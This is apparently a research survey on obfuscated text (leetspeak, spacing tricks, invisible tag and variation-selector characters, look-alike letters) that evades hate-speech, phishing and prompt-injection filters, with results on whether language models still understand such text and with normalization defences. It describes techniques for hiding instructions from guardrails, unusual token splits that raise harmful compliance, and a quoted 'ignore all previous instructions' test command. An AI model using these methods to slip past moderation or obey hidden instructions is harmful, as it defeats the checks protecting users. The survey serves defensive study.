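The table gives each detector's F1 score for hateful text. F1 combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and ranges from 0 for a detector that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. Because the researchers altered only hateful texts, the number of false alarms stayed the same, and every drop in a score comes from the detector missing more hateful texts.

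| Detector and training text | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Leetspeak | Spaces added inside words | All spaces removed | Common words appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character-based neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, Twitter set 1 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
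| Word-based CNN+GRU network, Twitter set 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Word-based CNN+GRU network, Twitter set 3 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Word-based LSTM network, Twitter set 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-based regression, Twitter set 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Added spaces had no measurable effect on the character-based detectors. The word "scope" contains 15 runs of one to five characters, and "sc ope" still contains nine of them. A word-based detector probably treats "sc" and "ope" as two unknown words. If the writer removes every space, the whole post becomes a single unknown word.

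Removing spaces hurt the character-based detectors, even though it leaves all 15 character runs in "scope" intact. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that these detectors also relied on runs containing a space, which mark where words begin and end. When the researchers removed all spaces from both the training and the test texts, the scores recovered to 0.74 and 0.72. This remedy doesn't work for word-based detectors. Training them on altered examples helped against most of the other changes but not against removed spaces, because a post without spaces becomes a single "word" that will almost never appear again.

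Differences in training text complicate the comparison. Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments, while the word-based ones were trained on tweets, which are much shorter. Training text clearly matters, since the same type of network scored 0.43 against added spaces after training on one set of tweets and 0.08 after training on another. But a word-based detector can't find a word inside an unbroken string, whatever its training text, so the character-based detectors' advantage on spacing is probably real.

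One word-based detector had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless text, so misspelling words would make a post more likely to pass. The detector didn't recognize over 40% of the words in an average sentence, which made it seem unusually good at passing tweets that were rude but not hateful.

Appending 10 to 50 harmless words affected both word-based and character-based detectors, because a classifier weighs everything in a text and enough friendly words can outweigh the hateful ones. This is a poor way to judge hate speech, since a threat followed by compliments is still a threat. With all spaces removed and one friendly word added, every word-based detector scored 0.01 or less, while the character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55.

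That combination also worked on Google's Perspective, lowering the toxicity scores of nine abusive sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37, below the 0.40 limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". Simple misspellings had become less effective. In a 2017 study, they lowered the same sentences' scores to 0.20 or less, but in 2018 the same misspelled versions scored between 0.38 and 0.94, presumably because Google had updated the service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) notes that Perspective is now closing.

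Spelling errors also hurt newer classifiers. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested a standard RoBERTa classifier on 3,000 tweets and found that its F1 score fell by 21 points, to 76%, when 15% of the characters were deleted. Adding characters at the same rate lowered it to 81%. Some of the loss from deletion is unavoidable, because people would also struggle to read text with that many characters missing.

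### Tests of moderation services

*HateCheck* (2020) introduced functional tests for hate-speech detectors. Each test is a set of short examples that checks one ability. Perspective, a commercial service, caught every direct threat in normal spelling, 89% of hateful posts with neighbouring letters swapped, and 68% of those in leetspeak. Two BERT classifiers caught only 48% and 44% of the leetspeak posts. SiftNinja, another commercial service, caught 16% of them, but it also caught less than 5% of the plainly worded threats, so spelling was not its main problem.

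*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, with separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) ran similar tests on ChatGPT, a general-purpose language model. Depending on the language, ChatGPT caught 86% to 100% of hateful posts with spaces between the letters and 93% to 100% of those in leetspeak.

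These results are far better than those of the BERT classifiers, but ChatGPT also flagged a lot of harmless text. It correctly labelled only 1% to 41% of posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Some of its success on altered posts may therefore come from a general tendency to flag text.

The live-streaming platform Twitch gives streamers an automatic chat filter called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it by sending messages to private streams that no other users could see. They took 50 offensive fragments that AutoMod always caught and had GPT-4o alter them in six ways, such as adding punctuation or changing the spelling. AutoMod caught only 4% of the fragments under some of these changes. It did better on a few very common slurs, which it recognized in every altered form except reversed spelling.

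AutoMod uses machine learning, but a drop from 100% to 4% would be expected from a keyword rule. Two other results from the audit also fit keyword matching. When the researchers inserted slurs into 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, it caught all of them. At its strictest setting, it flagged 98.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people.

OpenAI's omni-moderation service did only slightly better than its predecessor. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which programs altered machine-written hate speech until a detector stopped flagging it. Character-level changes succeeded against omni-moderation on 71% of the original 120 texts and 67% of a fresh sample. The lower figure is more reliable because the original set included six texts that the older service had already let through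 unaltered.

Across the five attack methods, success rates against the old and new services differed by about 5 percentage points on average, and were mostly lower against the new one. The character-level program was the least effective, probably because it edits only selected words, unlike many of the techniques Hackett and colleagues tested.

Most of the methods needed more than 100 queries per text, far more than an ordinary commenter would try. They also sometimes destroyed the message they were meant to preserve. In a small manual check, about 80% of the texts that got through after character-level changes were still as hateful as before.

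Altered spelling may account for very little of the hate speech that moderation services miss in practice. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services and examined 1,086 of the misses by hand. Spelling variations explained between 0% and 3% of each service's misses. Implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes or insinuation rather than slurs, explained 19% to 28%.

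That is good evidence that better handling of odd spelling wouldn't solve the larger problem. But the result may understate obfuscation, because it depends on which posts the test collections contain. Researchers often collect hate speech by searching for known phrases, as was done for one of Gröndahl and colleagues' Twitter sets, and such a search would miss any post that disguises the phrase.

### Altered Chinese text

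Writers can disguise Chinese words in ways that alphabets don't allow. Many Chinese characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. The character for "add", 加, combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"), so a writer can split it into two characters, 力口, and most readers will still recognize it. The writer can also replace the parts with similar-looking symbols from another script, such as the Japanese カ and ロ.

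In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 980 Chinese posts and asked 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to label each post before and after the change. On average, the miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 4.7. When they altered characters throughout a post, the miss rate rose by 12.5 points. Altering only the words that made a post hateful or harmless reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, about twice as much as altering only the words around them.

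More labels changed than these averages suggest. After the posts were altered, the models mislabelled 24.3% of those they had originally labelled correctly, yet overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points. On a smaller, balanced set of posts, the models had labelled about 65% correctly before any alteration. If that figure holds for the full set, the alterations turned about 16 in every 100 labels from right to wrong and about 11 from wrong to right. The original posts were also hard to classify, and two human annotators working separately often disagreed about them.

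Warning the models about deliberately altered characters helped only slightly. With text input, the share of correct labels that stayed correct after the alteration rose from 76.2% to 77.6% for symbols from other scripts, and from 83.6% to 84.6% for characters split into parts.

Real users also replace characters with others that sound alike. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) found that substituting sound-alike characters or emoji significantly weakened detection of offensive posts. In *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), Guo, He and colleagues object that most tests generate such replacements by rule and so miss the creativity of real users. They built their own test from replacements that people had written.

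A detector trained for the task can cope with at least rule-based obfuscation. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested BRACE, a detector built to identify harmful Chinese chats, on 500 examples. Rewriting half of the content words in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, lowered its F1 score by only 0.0014. Substituting sound-alike and look-alike characters didn't lower it. These changes all followed fixed rules, so the test doesn't address Guo and colleagues' objection.

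### The 2026 phishing campaign

The clearest recent case of obfuscation outside a laboratory comes from email. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft discovered while looking for something else. The company was searching for emails containing tag characters, invisible code points that can hide instructions for an AI model. An early version of the search flagged harmless messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters, so the team excluded those.

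On 8 February 2026, the search matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, most of them offering business loans and credit lines. The senders had put a single invisible tag character inside financial words, for example between "fun" and "ding" in "funding". The recipient saw the normal word, but a keyword rule or classifier might not recognize it. None of the messages the researchers sampled contained hidden instructions.

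Volume peaked at about 2.37 million messages on 26 February, and by late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. The messages nearly stopped every weekend, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. The high-volume phase ended after 15 May. The wider campaign began before the senders adopted tag characters and continued after they dropped them.

The trick seems to have helped the senders little against Microsoft's filters. Microsoft reports that over 99% of the messages were flagged by layers that didn't depend on detecting tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, links and authentication, which altering a word doesn't affect. The senders had used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, to try to benefit from its good reputation. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation gives messages with invisible characters the same verdict as their unaltered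 equivalents, and that it treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious.

Both companies were describing their own products, and Microsoft didn't publish how many messages would have passed a filter that read only the text. The 99% figure is therefore evidence for layered defences, but it doesn't measure how well text classifiers handle tag characters. A remainder of just under 1% could still have been more than 20,000 messages on the busiest day, although the search for tag characters may have caught some of them.

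### What changes when the reader is a person

A recipient can still read "funding" normally if it contains an invisible character, or a homoglyph that the font draws like the original letter. Visible changes make text harder to read as they accumulate. One digit in a word barely slows a reader down, but a whole message in leetspeak takes effort, and hidden encoding leaves nothing to read. A phisher wants a hurried stranger to click on a link, so the message has to be easy to read. People who post abuse may be able to expect more effort from their readers, especially in a group that already knows the code.

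Gröndahl and colleagues tried to keep the altered text readable for people. They swapped letters only in the middle of words, because psychologists had found that the first and last letters matter more for reading. They acknowledged that removing every space makes a text noticeably harder to read, but argued that a determined writer would still get the message across. They ran no tests with people, so they showed only that the detectors failed.

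Wang and colleagues showed two annotators 572 altered characters without any context, and the annotators identified the original 99% of the time. The rate is high partly because the researchers had already discarded alterations they considered unrecognizable. In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, annotators preferred the version with symbols from other scripts in 148 cases and the version split into Chinese parts in 20.

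When given text, the models had more trouble with the version that people preferred. They kept 76% of their correct labels when the symbols came from other scripts and 84% when the characters were split into parts. When given a picture of the same post, they did slightly better with symbols from other scripts (81%) than with split characters (78%). A picture preserves the resemblance between a Japanese symbol and a Chinese character, which is lost in their code points.

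If people can read an altered post, it can still hurt or deceive someone, and a moderation filter should catch it. But human readability is only weak evidence that a chatbot would follow an instruction written in the same way. Conversely, some language models can decode messages in invisible characters that no person would notice.

Which defences make sense also depends on whether the text is meant for a person or a language model. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message, then extract and classify the visible words, which are the ones the recipient sees. The same method would miss any instruction hidden in invisible characters if it were the only filter in front of a language model.

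## When the protected model still understands the text

An altered message that gets past the filter has completed only the first of three steps. The protected model must then recover the meaning, and it must act on what it has understood, by following the planted instruction or answering the harmful request. The chance of all three is a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

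P(success) = P(filter misses) × P(model understands | filter misses) × P(model acts | filter misses and model understands)

The table works this out for four kinds of text, with invented numbers.

| Text | Filter misses | Model understands | Model acts | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5% | 100% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Lightly altered | 30% | 98% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Heavily altered | 95% | 20% | 10% | 1.9% |
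| Hidden | 100% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The heavy alteration evades detection three times as often as the light one but succeeds less often, because the model can't read most of it. An evasion rate of 100% sets only the first factor to 1, so the attack's success rate can still be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because at 2.9% per attempt, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

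The second factor covers only the texts that the filter missed, so multiplying rates from separate studies can give the wrong result. Suppose a filter misses 60 of 100 altered texts, and a model tested on its own understands 60 of the same 100. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 36 texts that pass the filter and that the model understands. But if the filter mostly misses the most garbled texts, the number could be as low as 20, and if it misses exactly the ones the model understands, the number is 60. Researchers can measure the actual number only by testing the filter and the model on the same texts.

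### Tolerance of unusual token splits

A large model can read text that confuses a filter partly because it copes with broken tokens. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing only how the text was split into tokens. A tokenizer normally splits a given word the same way every time, although its vocabulary allows other splits. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin" but could also split it into "peng" and "uin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*).

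The table shows how much of their normal performance three models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models are about the same size, so the gaps between them probably come from training. Models that did better on normally split text also tolerated odd splits better.

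Geh and colleagues found that accuracy declines gradually as the split into tokens departs further from the standard one. Their test had only 15 questions and used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, but Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern, with finer splits generally reducing accuracy more.

Models may learn this tolerance from ordinary text. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so a model has to learn something about spelling to connect the two. It probably also learns from typos and slang in web text, and a large model has more capacity to do so. Context also helps, since the surrounding words limit what an altered word could be.

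Zheng and colleagues then tested how Llama 3.1 8B handles oddly split words. It repeated them correctly 92.0% of the time. But when asked to pick the misspelled word between a real typo and a correctly spelled word with an odd split, it was right 55.8% of the time, close to guessing. The model apparently treats an odd split as a misspelling but still recovers the word.

Without instruction training, the model recognized the words almost as well (90.8%), but models of this kind replied with nonsense, probably because they were imitating the misspellings in the input. Instruction training, which separates the user's message from the model's answer, made the replies fluent. A model can therefore understand a text without being able to respond usefully.

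Unusual splits can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Geh and colleagues searched for splits with this effect. On one collection of requests, they raised Llama 3's average score for useful compliance from 0.023 to 0.275, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same splits raised Llama Guard's miss rate from 3.3% to 16.2%. Their explanation is that pretraining uses enough text for a model to learn a word's meaning under many possible splits, whereas safety training uses far less text and mainly covers the standard split.

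These results suggest that altering characters, which forces unusual token splits, could make a model less likely to refuse a request it understands. They don't measure character-level obfuscation itself, because someone typing into a chatbot can't directly choose how the text is split into tokens.

The tolerance has limits. *Tokenization Matters! Degrading Large Language Models through Challenging Their Tokenization* (2024) presents a set of texts that are hard to tokenize correctly. These texts worsened the answers of leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) runs similar comparisons in several languages and finds, as its title indicates, that tolerance varies between them.

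### Noise after every letter

Inserted characters break up tokens and add noise that the model has to ignore. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, studied such insertions as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. They inserted one, two or three invisible variation selectors after every visible character, then measured how many school-level maths problems each model solved.

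| Model | Clean text | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning mode | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning mode | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

With one selector per character, half of the characters DeepSeek-Reasoner received were noise, yet it lost only 6 percentage points. Larger models did better within each family, but family mattered at least as much as size. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than a Qwen model less than half its size.

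To measure the effect of token splitting without the added noise, the researchers also gave models clean text with one token per character. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3 30B lost less than 3 points from splitting alone, compared with 51 points when one selector followed each character, so noise was the main problem for that model. Splitting alone did much more harm to very small models, with Qwen3 0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. Most prompt-attack detectors are even smaller. Their task is easier than solving a maths problem, but the result fits the idea that a small filter depends more on intact tokens than the model it protects.

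Qwen3 30B coped better with repeated characters than with random ones. It solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same invisible selector, but about 2% when each was drawn at random from all 256 selectors. Visible asterisks reduced accuracy roughly as much as the random selectors did.

Longer texts were harder to read when obfuscated. Adding irrelevant background to a problem made no difference when the text was clean, but with one selector per character, the longest addition cut Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%. Context evidently helps only if enough of it is intact. A long jailbreak with noise after every letter may therefore be harder for a model to follow than a short instruction altered in the same way.

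Telling the model about the noise helped considerably. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3 30B improved from 43.4% to 66.0% when the prompt asked it to remove the meaningless characters first, and to 78.8% when the prompt included a worked example. The example raised Llama 3.1 70B from 10.0% to 50.8%. An attacker could add such an explanation, but the filter could read it too unless the attacker also disguised it.

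The models don't seem to strip out the noise by following a rule. Qwen3 30B wrote out a cleaned-up version of the problem in about two-thirds of its answers, and 50% of those answers were correct, compared with 33% of the others. But it wrote the problem in whole words, not letter by letter, which suggests that it had already recovered the meaning. The models also become less reliable as the text gets longer, which shouldn't happen with a mechanical rule for skipping every second character. Zhuo and colleagues found parts of the network that attend mainly to the real characters, but they acknowledge that this doesn't explain the whole process.

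Solving a maths problem is a strict test of comprehension, because one misread number makes the answer wrong. A model might still understand the gist of an instruction at a noise level where it fails at maths.

### Where comprehension fails

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) measured comprehension and compliance together. Maddula wrote 300 harmful requests in seven forms each and gave the resulting 2,100 prompts to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A larger language model sorted most of the 10,500 responses into four groups: harmful compliance, safe response, failure to understand, and unclear. The table omits the unclear responses, which never exceeded 1.4%.

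| Form of the request | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Failure to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| Emoji added | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Leetspeak | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Leetspeak with look-alike letters | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% |
| Base64, a standard code for data | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

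The models understood nearly every request with emoji or invisible characters, but the study placed these around the request, leaving the words intact. Zhuo and colleagues found that the outcome can be very different when invisible characters follow every letter.

No alteration raised harmful compliance above the 22.87% baseline for the five models combined. Look-alike letters slightly raised it for two individual models, but the only statistically significant increase was for Mistral 7B, which complied with 91.00% of the unaltered requests and 98.67% of the emoji versions. Mistral produced 85% of all the harmful responses in the study, so the combined rates mostly reflect its behavior.

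The combined figure for leetspeak also averages very different models. Gemma 2 9B failed to understand 3% of the leetspeak requests, Llama 3.1 8B 37% and Mistral 84%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which Maddula reports separately because some of its settings changed during the run, failed to understand 4%. It complied with only 1.67% of the leetspeak requests, so a model can understand such a request and still not comply.

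Some failures were complete misreadings. Mistral interpreted the leetspeak version of "step-by-step" as image dimensions of 573 by 573 pixels. It also claimed to have decoded a Base64 request, then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

Maddula also tracked the 343 requests that had produced harmful compliance in their unaltered form. When these were written in leetspeak, 26 still produced harmful compliance, 67 received safe responses, and the models failed to understand 242. Measuring only compliance would have made the models look much safer, although most of the drop came from their failure to understand the requests.

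These counts can be used to estimate the last two factors of the product. If every safe response means that the model understood the request, the five models together understood 62.8% of the leetspeak prompts and complied with 3.8% of those. Mistral complied with at least 53% of the leetspeak requests it understood, but it understood so few that it barely affects the combined rate. A developer therefore needs the rates for the model behind the filter, not an average over several models.

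The failure rate for leetspeak may be too high. A person checked 29 responses to leetspeak and encoded prompts that the automatic judge had labelled as failures, and agreed with 19 of the labels. The study also used compressed versions of the models, which may read altered text less well than the full versions. The rate could also be too low, because short refusals counted as safe responses, and a model can refuse a strange-looking prompt without understanding it. The study included no harmless prompts to show how often that happened.

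Models can also understand altered text but have no reason to act on it. In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), models analysed code whose comments contained sensitive phrases in leetspeak. The leetspeak affected what they recognized but didn't lead them to plan any action. The task was only to analyse the code, so the result could differ when the task is to carry out instructions.

### Hidden text needs hints and tools

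A model can't use context to read a message made entirely of invisible characters. It has to know or work out the code. Graves added hidden instructions to trivia questions, telling the model to reply with a particular wrong answer. Graves varied how much the developer's standing instructions revealed about the code and whether the model could run programs. The next table shows how often each model followed the hidden instruction, averaged over all hint levels.

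| Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

With neither a hint nor a tool, no model followed more than 1.1% of the hidden instructions. With a tool but no hint, the rate ranged from 0 to 11%. With a tool and an explanation of the encoding, the most susceptible combinations reached 98 to 100%. The models that complied usually wrote a short program to convert the invisible characters into letters.

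Compliance also depended on the type of invisible character. With a tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions hidden in zero-width characters but almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters and 48 to 68% of those in zero-width characters. Graves suspects that differences in the companies' tokenizers or training data explain these results.

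These rates combine the second and third steps, because a model that decoded an instruction but ignored it counted as not following it. The instructions were harmless, so safety training gave the models little reason to refuse. But some became more cautious when the hidden text included a command to ignore all previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 followed 23.9% of these aggressive instructions and 32.0% of the polite ones. The comparison probably understates its caution, since every aggressive instruction came with a full explanation of the code, but only about a third of the polite ones did. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the aggressive instructions more often than the polite ones, but the fuller explanations may account for that.

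The same reasoning applies to the 100% evasion rate that Hackett and colleagues measured for text hidden in emoji. That technique uses variation selectors, which Graves didn't test, so the comparison is only an analogy. If models handle them similarly, a chatbot without a hint or a code tool would follow at most around 1% of the hidden instructions, even though all of them evaded the guardrails. An agent that can run code and has decoding instructions could follow nearly all of them. Zhuo and colleagues mention a 2025 demonstration by Paul Butler in which models partly decoded text hidden in variation selectors when given the scheme.

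Attackers may not be able to supply that hint. Someone who plants hidden text in a web page usually doesn't control the developer's instructions. A user attempting a jailbreak can explain the code in the message itself, but that gives the filter visible text to classify, so it may no longer miss every attempt.

When Hackett and colleagues placed their detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, 90.15% of the injections hidden in tag characters got past them. In Graves's tests, the same model followed only 0.1% of the instructions hidden that way, even though some prompts explained the encoding and some gave it a tool. If both rates applied to the same attacks, fewer than one hidden injection in a thousand would succeed. Claude Opus 4's results with tag characters show that other models would be at much greater risk.

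### Confusion can look like safety

Maddula's results show models that seem safer because they don't understand the request. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (Habib, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect, called a "containment mirage", with insults in Bangla. The researchers asked five models to explain 53 Bangla slurs and their closest English equivalents. Annotators recorded whether each answer gave the right meaning and whether it repeated the slur. The researchers then put spaces between the letters of each slur and asked again.

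| Language and spelling | Correct meaning | Slur repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla, normal | 89.06% | 92.83% |
| Bangla, spaced | 76.23% | 68.68% |
| English, normal | 96.98% | 92.83% |
| English, spaced | 87.55% | 45.28% |

Habib and colleagues attribute the drop in the last column to broken tokens, which left the models confused or unable to produce a sensible answer. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had become more careful. For one Bangla slur with added spaces, only 20% of the answers gave the right meaning and none repeated the word.

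This explanation works better for Bangla than for English. About 24% of the answers about spaced Bangla slurs got the meaning wrong. If all of those answers would otherwise have repeated the slur, they could account for nearly all of the 24-point drop in repetition. In English, only about 12% of the answers got the meaning wrong, while repetition fell by 48 points, so at least 73% of that drop must have another cause. The models may have explained the word without writing it out, or written it only with the spaces, which the annotators might not have counted as repetition.

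Repeating a slur to explain it is also a weak measure of harm, since dictionaries do the same. The experiment is more useful as a warning that unwanted output may fall because a model is confused, and may return when a better model or prompt removes the confusion. Asking the models to reason step by step raised correct explanations in Bangla to 94.72% and repetition of the slurs to 96.23%.

### What the filter studies tested

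Hackett and colleagues measured evasion only by the detectors' labels. They report no replies from GPT-4o-mini, the model the detectors protected. They write that language models can still understand and carry out altered prompts, and say they checked whether their own altered prompts still worked. But they give no figures for this check and concede that the question needs more rigorous measurement.

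The omission matters because several of the most effective techniques also change the text most. None of the comprehension experiments above included upside-down or backwards text, which got nearly every jailbreak past the detectors. Replacing letters with digits got 81% of injections past the detectors, and the five models Maddula tested failed to understand between 3% and 84% of leetspeak prompts. If the two sets of rates were independent and applied to the same texts, roughly 13% to 79% of the injections would both pass the filter and make sense to the model, before counting any refusals.

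Even that wide range may overstate the attacker's chances. In Hackett and colleagues' printed examples, two of the digits each stand for two letters, so the model must infer which letter the writer meant. Maddula's version gives each letter its own digit.

Changing a text to evade a filter can also remove its harmful meaning. One of the word-level programs that Hackett and colleagues tested changed a request for "sensitive" information about a patient into one for "specific" information. The detector did not flag the new request, and they counted this as an evasion even though the request was less clearly harmful.

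The comprehension studies by Zhuo and colleagues, Maddula, and Graves tested models without a filter in front of them, so they can't show which of the texts the models understood would have passed one. *Overflip* tested filters and language models together but left the prompts' original characters unchanged.

To help fill the gap, researchers could alter harmless sentences in the same ways and ask the protected model to repeat them in normal spelling, much as Zheng and colleagues did with single words. The model would have no reason to refuse, so a wrong answer would usually mean it hadn't understood the text.

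## Cleaning text before it is classified

A developer can make filtering easier by normalizing each message before it is classified, restoring ordinary letters wherever software can work out what they were. Normalization is usually a series of small steps, each of which undoes one kind of change. The table shows five of these steps applied to the word "scope".

| Step | Before | After | What the step can't do |
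|---|---|---|---|
| Convert to a standard Unicode form | ｓｃｏｐｅ | scope | Replace letters from another alphabet |
| Remove invisible characters | scope, with a zero-width space inside | scope | Read a message written in invisible characters |
| Map look-alikes | scope, in Cyrillic letters | scope | Distinguish a disguised English word from a real Russian one |
| Repair spacing | s c o p e | scope | Find the word boundaries if the writer spaced every letter evenly |
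| Reverse leetspeak | sc0pe | scope | Know which digits are really digits |

No step restores a missing letter or undoes a change of wording.

### Standard forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms, based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two ways of encoding é, represent the same character and should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that have the same underlying identity but may look different, such as wide and narrow letters, or ¼ and 1/4.

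The NFD form splits accented letters into a letter and its marks, and NFC does the same but then recombines them where possible. NFKD and NFKC also replace compatibility variants. NFC therefore leaves a full-width "scope" unchanged, while NFKC converts it to ordinary letters.

Unicode normalization does not change Cyrillic look-alikes, because the Cyrillic es is a separate letter and not a variant of the Latin c. It also leaves leetspeak unchanged, because none of the four normalization forms alters plain ASCII text (basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks).

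NFKC can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Its FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names, especially where security is a concern. A filter's input is general text, but security is also a concern, so neither recommendation fully fits.

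Conversion can make a text longer. Under NFKC, one Arabic character expands to 18 characters, so an application should check a message's length after converting it. Otherwise the end of the message may fall beyond the classifier's input limit.

### Invisible characters

NFKC keeps zero-width characters, so a pipeline has to remove them separately. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) deletes everything in Unicode's "format" category, which includes zero-width characters and direction controls. Unicode classes variation selectors as combining marks, not format characters, so a developer who wants to catch text hidden in an emoji has to handle them separately.

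A pipeline has to put reordered letters into display order before it deletes direction controls, as the Unicode Consortium's procedure for comparing look-alike strings does.

Even simple deletion can fail. Amazon Web Services' *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a weakness in a commonly recommended Java program for removing tag characters. Java stores each tag character as two halves, so if stray halves surround a complete character, deleting that character joins them into a new one. The guide's solution is to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing and to remove stray halves.

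AWS's Java sample also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, a side effect the guide doesn't mention. The sample looks for stray surrogate halves by checking only the last 16 bits of each code point, and the last 16 bits of these characters fall in the same range.

### Look-alikes

To replace look-alikes, a pipeline needs a table of which characters resemble each other. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, the confusables data used in its skeleton test, but says that developers "should definitely not" use it to normalize identifiers.

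One reason is that the table treats resemblance as transitive. If A resembles B and B resembles C, it groups A with C even if nobody would confuse the two. Resemblance also depends on the font. The groupings can change between Unicode versions, whereas the standard forms are stable.

The table also conflicts with NFKC on some characters, so the order in which a filter applies the two matters. For example, NFKC converts the long s (ſ) of old printed books to s, but the table maps it to f. "ſhip" therefore becomes "ship" if NFKC runs first and "fhip" if the table is applied first. The blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by paultendo, recommends that developers take both into account.

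A smaller table may work better. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared their own table of 47 pairs with one of the 1,861 entries in the Unicode data that map to ASCII characters, while testing nine detectors of AI-written text.

| | 47 pairs | 1,861 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection after cleaning, as a share of detection on unaltered text | 86–104% | 80–105% |
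| Unaltered documents rewritten | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that raised more false alarms on unaltered human writing | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The larger table removed far more look-alikes but didn't improve detection, partly because it often replaced them with the wrong character. For example, it converts a look-alike of capital I to a lowercase L, which would misspell "India". The comparison favours the small table, though, because Shill and Nandi built it around the characters their test attack used. An attacker who chose other characters would get past it more easily.

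### Spacing and leetspeak

Reducing repeated spaces between words to one is easy and usually harmless, although it destroys the indentation that some programming languages depend on. Rejoining spaced-out letters requires guesswork because "N o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here". A program that joins every run of single letters would also merge the initials in "J R R Tolkien". Prompt Guard 2 avoids this guesswork by removing all spaces and using its tokenizer to find the words.

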